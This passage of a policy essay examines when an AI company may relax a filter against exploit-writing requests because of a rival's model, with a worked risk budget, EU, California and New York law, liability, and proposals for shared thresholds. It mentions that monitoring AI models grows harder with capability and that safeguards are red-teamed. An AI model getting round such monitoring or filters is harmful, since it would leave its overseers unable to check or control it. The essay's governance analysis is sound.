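All three rules depend on agreed measures. Air-quality officials can measure concentrations with instruments. Core damage is too rare to count, but the NRC endorses a common standard, written by two engineering societies, for estimating its frequency. Railways have long accident records. AI companies have no common unit for the risk of misuse, and Ziosi and colleagues find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of advanced AI.

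Each rule also has an authority that can refuse a request. A nuclear plant's operator cannot approve its own licence change, and a factory's operator cannot decide how much of the increment the factory has used. An AI company can currently approve its own relaxations and decide how much risk they have added, and it has no way to make its rivals share a limit.

### A procedure for an AI company

A company can still copy much of this structure on its own. For example, a hypothetical company wants to relax a filter that blocks most requests for its model to write working exploits for security flaws. A rival already sells an equally capable closed model without such a filter.

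It first sets a baseline dated 1 January, recording the versions of both models, who can use them, and the expected harm with its filter in place. It measures harm by the number of intrusions that cause more than $10 million of damage. Attackers make 2,000 attempts a year, of which about 1% would succeed without AI and 1.5% succeed with a model's help.

The company estimates that 85% of attempts already involve the rival's model, and that its own filter lets through 10% of the rest. The expected total is then 28.65 intrusions a year, compared with 20 in a world without AI models. This assumes, for simplicity, that a second model adds nothing and that the number of attempts stays the same.

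The company then sets its limits:

- No single relaxation may add more than 0.5 intrusions a year (the tolerance, ε).
- All its relaxations since 1 January may add no more than 1 in total.
- It will relax nothing while the estimated total from all sources is above 35.

It must do this before it estimates the effect of the relaxation. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk in the first stage, before anyone identifies or analyses particular risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests a useful form for such a limit, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

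The company also sets the standard of evidence in advance. It decides that the highest plausible estimate, not the best guess, must stay within ε. Its least certain figure is the share of attempts that already involve the rival's model, which could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It compares two versions of the relaxation:

| Proposal | Remaining attackers who get help | Lowest estimate of ΔR | Best estimate | Highest estimate |
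|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relax the filter for everyone | 40% | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Relax it for verified customers only | 25% | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.375 |

The first proposal fails, although its best estimate is within ε. The second passes, even allowing for attackers who use stolen accounts. An earlier relaxation that year had a highest estimate of 0.4, so it and the second proposal together use 0.775 of the allowance of 1. A later relaxation that might add 0.3 would be within ε but exceed the remaining 0.225.

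Under the zero-increase rule, the company would refuse both proposals, since even their lowest estimates are above zero. It could combine the second with another measure, such as faster detection of stolen accounts, if it could show that this measure would prevent at least 0.375 intrusions a year, enough to offset the increase even on the least favourable estimate. The company can therefore use the same record to apply either rule.

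These figures look more precise than they are. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warns that a numerical limit can tempt companies to produce artificially low ones. It recommends using risk limits mainly to work out limits on capability, which are easier to test. Something similar is possible here. At the high end of the estimate, 500 attempts a year do not involve the rival's model, and help adds half a percentage point to the success of each. The largest acceptable rise in the share of attackers who get help is:

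0.5 / (500 × 0.005) = 0.20

The filter may therefore let through at most 30% of these attackers, up from 10%. Testers can check directly whether the filter meets this limit by trying to get past it, but the other figures in the calculation are still estimates.

The evidence should form one structured argument that a critic can follow. OpenAI now wants this kind of documentation before it continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. An argument for relaxing one filter covers much less, so it should be easier to write.

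Someone outside the product team should decide whether to relax a safeguard, and must be able to refuse. A company could give this power to a safety committee and have an outside evaluator check the estimate of added risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Such an evaluator could see the tests the company left out as well as those it reported.

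The company then publishes the decision, with the baseline date, the range of estimates, the remaining allowance and the names of the people who approved it. It can withhold details that would mainly help attackers, such as which requests now get past the filter, and give those details to the evaluator instead. If the allowance weren't published, outsiders couldn't tell that the company had already used more than three-quarters of it.

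Finally, the company must restore the filter if the reason for relaxing it disappears. Suppose the rival adds a good filter in June, and the share of attempts that involve its model falls from 85% to 20%. The relaxation now adds:

2,000 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.005 = 1.2 intrusions a year

This is more than twice ε. But total risk has fallen from about 28.9 to 24 because of the rival's improvement, so a company that watched only the total would think things were going well. Restoring its filter would lower the total further, to 22.8. Doing so within two weeks would limit the extra harm to about 0.05 intrusions, whereas waiting six months for a scheduled review would allow about 0.6.

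The relaxation should also expire when the company releases a more capable model, since the rival's model may no longer be equivalent. This matters particularly if the rival's model has open weights, which give attackers a lasting alternative to the company's present model but not to its next one.

### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing this requirement in August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. It treats security measures, which protect a model's weights from theft, separately from safety measures, such as refusals and monitoring.

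Commitment 6 of the Code, on security, explicitly exempts a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Williams and colleagues therefore think that companies may compare their models with open models when they assess security risks.

The exemption is narrow. A closed rival with poor security doesn't count, because its weights are not available for download. Read literally, the exemption excludes a model that only matches the best open one. It is unclear whether a model that is worse overall but better at biology counts as "inferior". Google DeepMind's provision is looser, since it covers models whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models.

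Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may use the same reasoning for safety. Commitment 5, which covers safety measures, lacks the exemption that the drafters wrote for security. A company could argue that the law concerns risks that stem from its model, and that little risk stems from a model that gives attackers nothing new. But the drafters could easily have written an exemption for safety too.

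Other parts of the Code also count against the company's argument. A company must set criteria in advance for which systemic risks it will accept, and it may go ahead only if the risk from its model meets them. The Code allows lighter assessment for some models that are comparable to an existing one, but the existing model must be acceptably safe, so a reckless rival's model does not qualify. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, it is safer to assume that a relaxed safety measure must still leave the model's own risk at an acceptable level.

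### When a company changes or departs from its framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, but doesn't limit added risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

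Whether a relaxation is legal therefore depends on what the company has already written in its framework. If the framework contains a relaxation clause and the company meets its conditions, the company has complied, and the rule on material changes does not seem to apply. If there is no such clause, the company can add one and explain why, but it breaks the law if it simply weakens a safeguard that the framework promises. A vague clause makes a violation much harder to prove, because the company can say that the increase in risk was not "meaningful".

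OpenAI's relaxation clause is in its Preparedness Framework, not in the Frontier Governance Framework that it offers for legal purposes. OpenAI says that its internal practices under the Preparedness Framework go beyond current legal requirements. A relaxation might therefore depart from the Preparedness Framework without breaching the Frontier Governance Framework. It could still violate the California act's separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it.

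New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that operates in both states will have to check its relaxation against each law. Neither law sets a value for ε, so both mainly make a company's own promises enforceable.

A $1 million penalty is small compared with the savings from removing a major safeguard. If removing one saved a company $50 million a year, the fine for a single violation would be about a week's savings. Damage to the company's reputation, or a lawsuit by someone the model harmed, could cost far more.

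### Liability when several companies contribute

Complying with a published framework does not protect a company from every claim for damages. Liability in ordinary negligence law depends on whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and a company that relaxed a safeguard because of a rival can readily argue that the attacker would have used the rival's model instead.

Courts do not always accept this kind of answer when several defendants contributed to a harm. Williams and colleagues' asbestos example resembles *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, a 2002 decision of the UK's House of Lords. Workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and medical knowledge was too limited to prove which employer's asbestos was responsible. The court held the employers liable because each had materially increased the risk. A company that publishes a positive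 estimate of ΔR would be admitting something similar, although English courts have applied this rule only in narrow circumstances.

Williams and colleagues suggest sexual images made without a person's consent as an AI example, because several models can contribute to harming one person. Someone might use one model to generate a body and another to add the victim's face. Each company could argue that other models would have done the same step if its own had not. That argument might not protect either company under doctrines that drop the usual test of causation.

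The company's position is weaker still if the attacker used only its model, because the company must then rely on a claim about what the attacker would have done otherwise. In the worked example, the company estimated that 15% of attempts did not involve the rival's model, and a victim's lawyer could quote that estimate against it. A court would also have to decide whether the company owed the victim a duty and how much blame to place on the criminal. These questions remain largely unsettled for AI models.

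It would probably be a mistake for a company to keep no records of a relaxation, since it would then have no evidence that it took reasonable care, and a court could still learn of the relaxation from staff or logs. A record of a cautious estimate, an independent decision and prompt restoration of the safeguard would help the company more than having no record.

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a federal law under which developers would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The federal rules would be a minimum, and states could require more.

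### Proposals for shared thresholds

Companies would have less reason to relax safeguards if their rivals had to meet the same standards. OpenAI called for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which it posted on 21 September 2026. It went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI argues there that its aim of empowering people is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to them.

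OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing the first limit, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behavior, since OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), he wants developers to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements needed at each threshold.

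OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and tends to fall as models improve.

Perplexity would be a poor threshold on its own. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even though one is much more dangerous. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal combines perplexity with other evaluations, which would have to make up for these faults.

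Amodei's outline for legislation, published the same day, gives the state a stronger role. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the law would allow a model's training or use to be blocked if its capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards. A company could then report a careless rival to the authorities instead of copying its behavior.

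The proposal from Anthropic's CEO also shows that a company may accept a much longer wait under a common rule than it would alone. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors, but Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days by itself. He still opposes a full pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think his plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

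A shared threshold also needs a probability. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an earlier draft bill from Anthropic, obtained by Politico, would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures specify how bad an event must be, but not how likely. Under US aviation rules, which specify both, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

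*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to choose such numbers, because the public bears the risk. A regulator could also give all developers a single allowance to share, as clean-air law does for the factories in an area. But it could not apply the new threshold to copies of open models that people had already downloaded, so companies would still argue that their own safeguards no longer achieve much against the dangerous abilities those models have.
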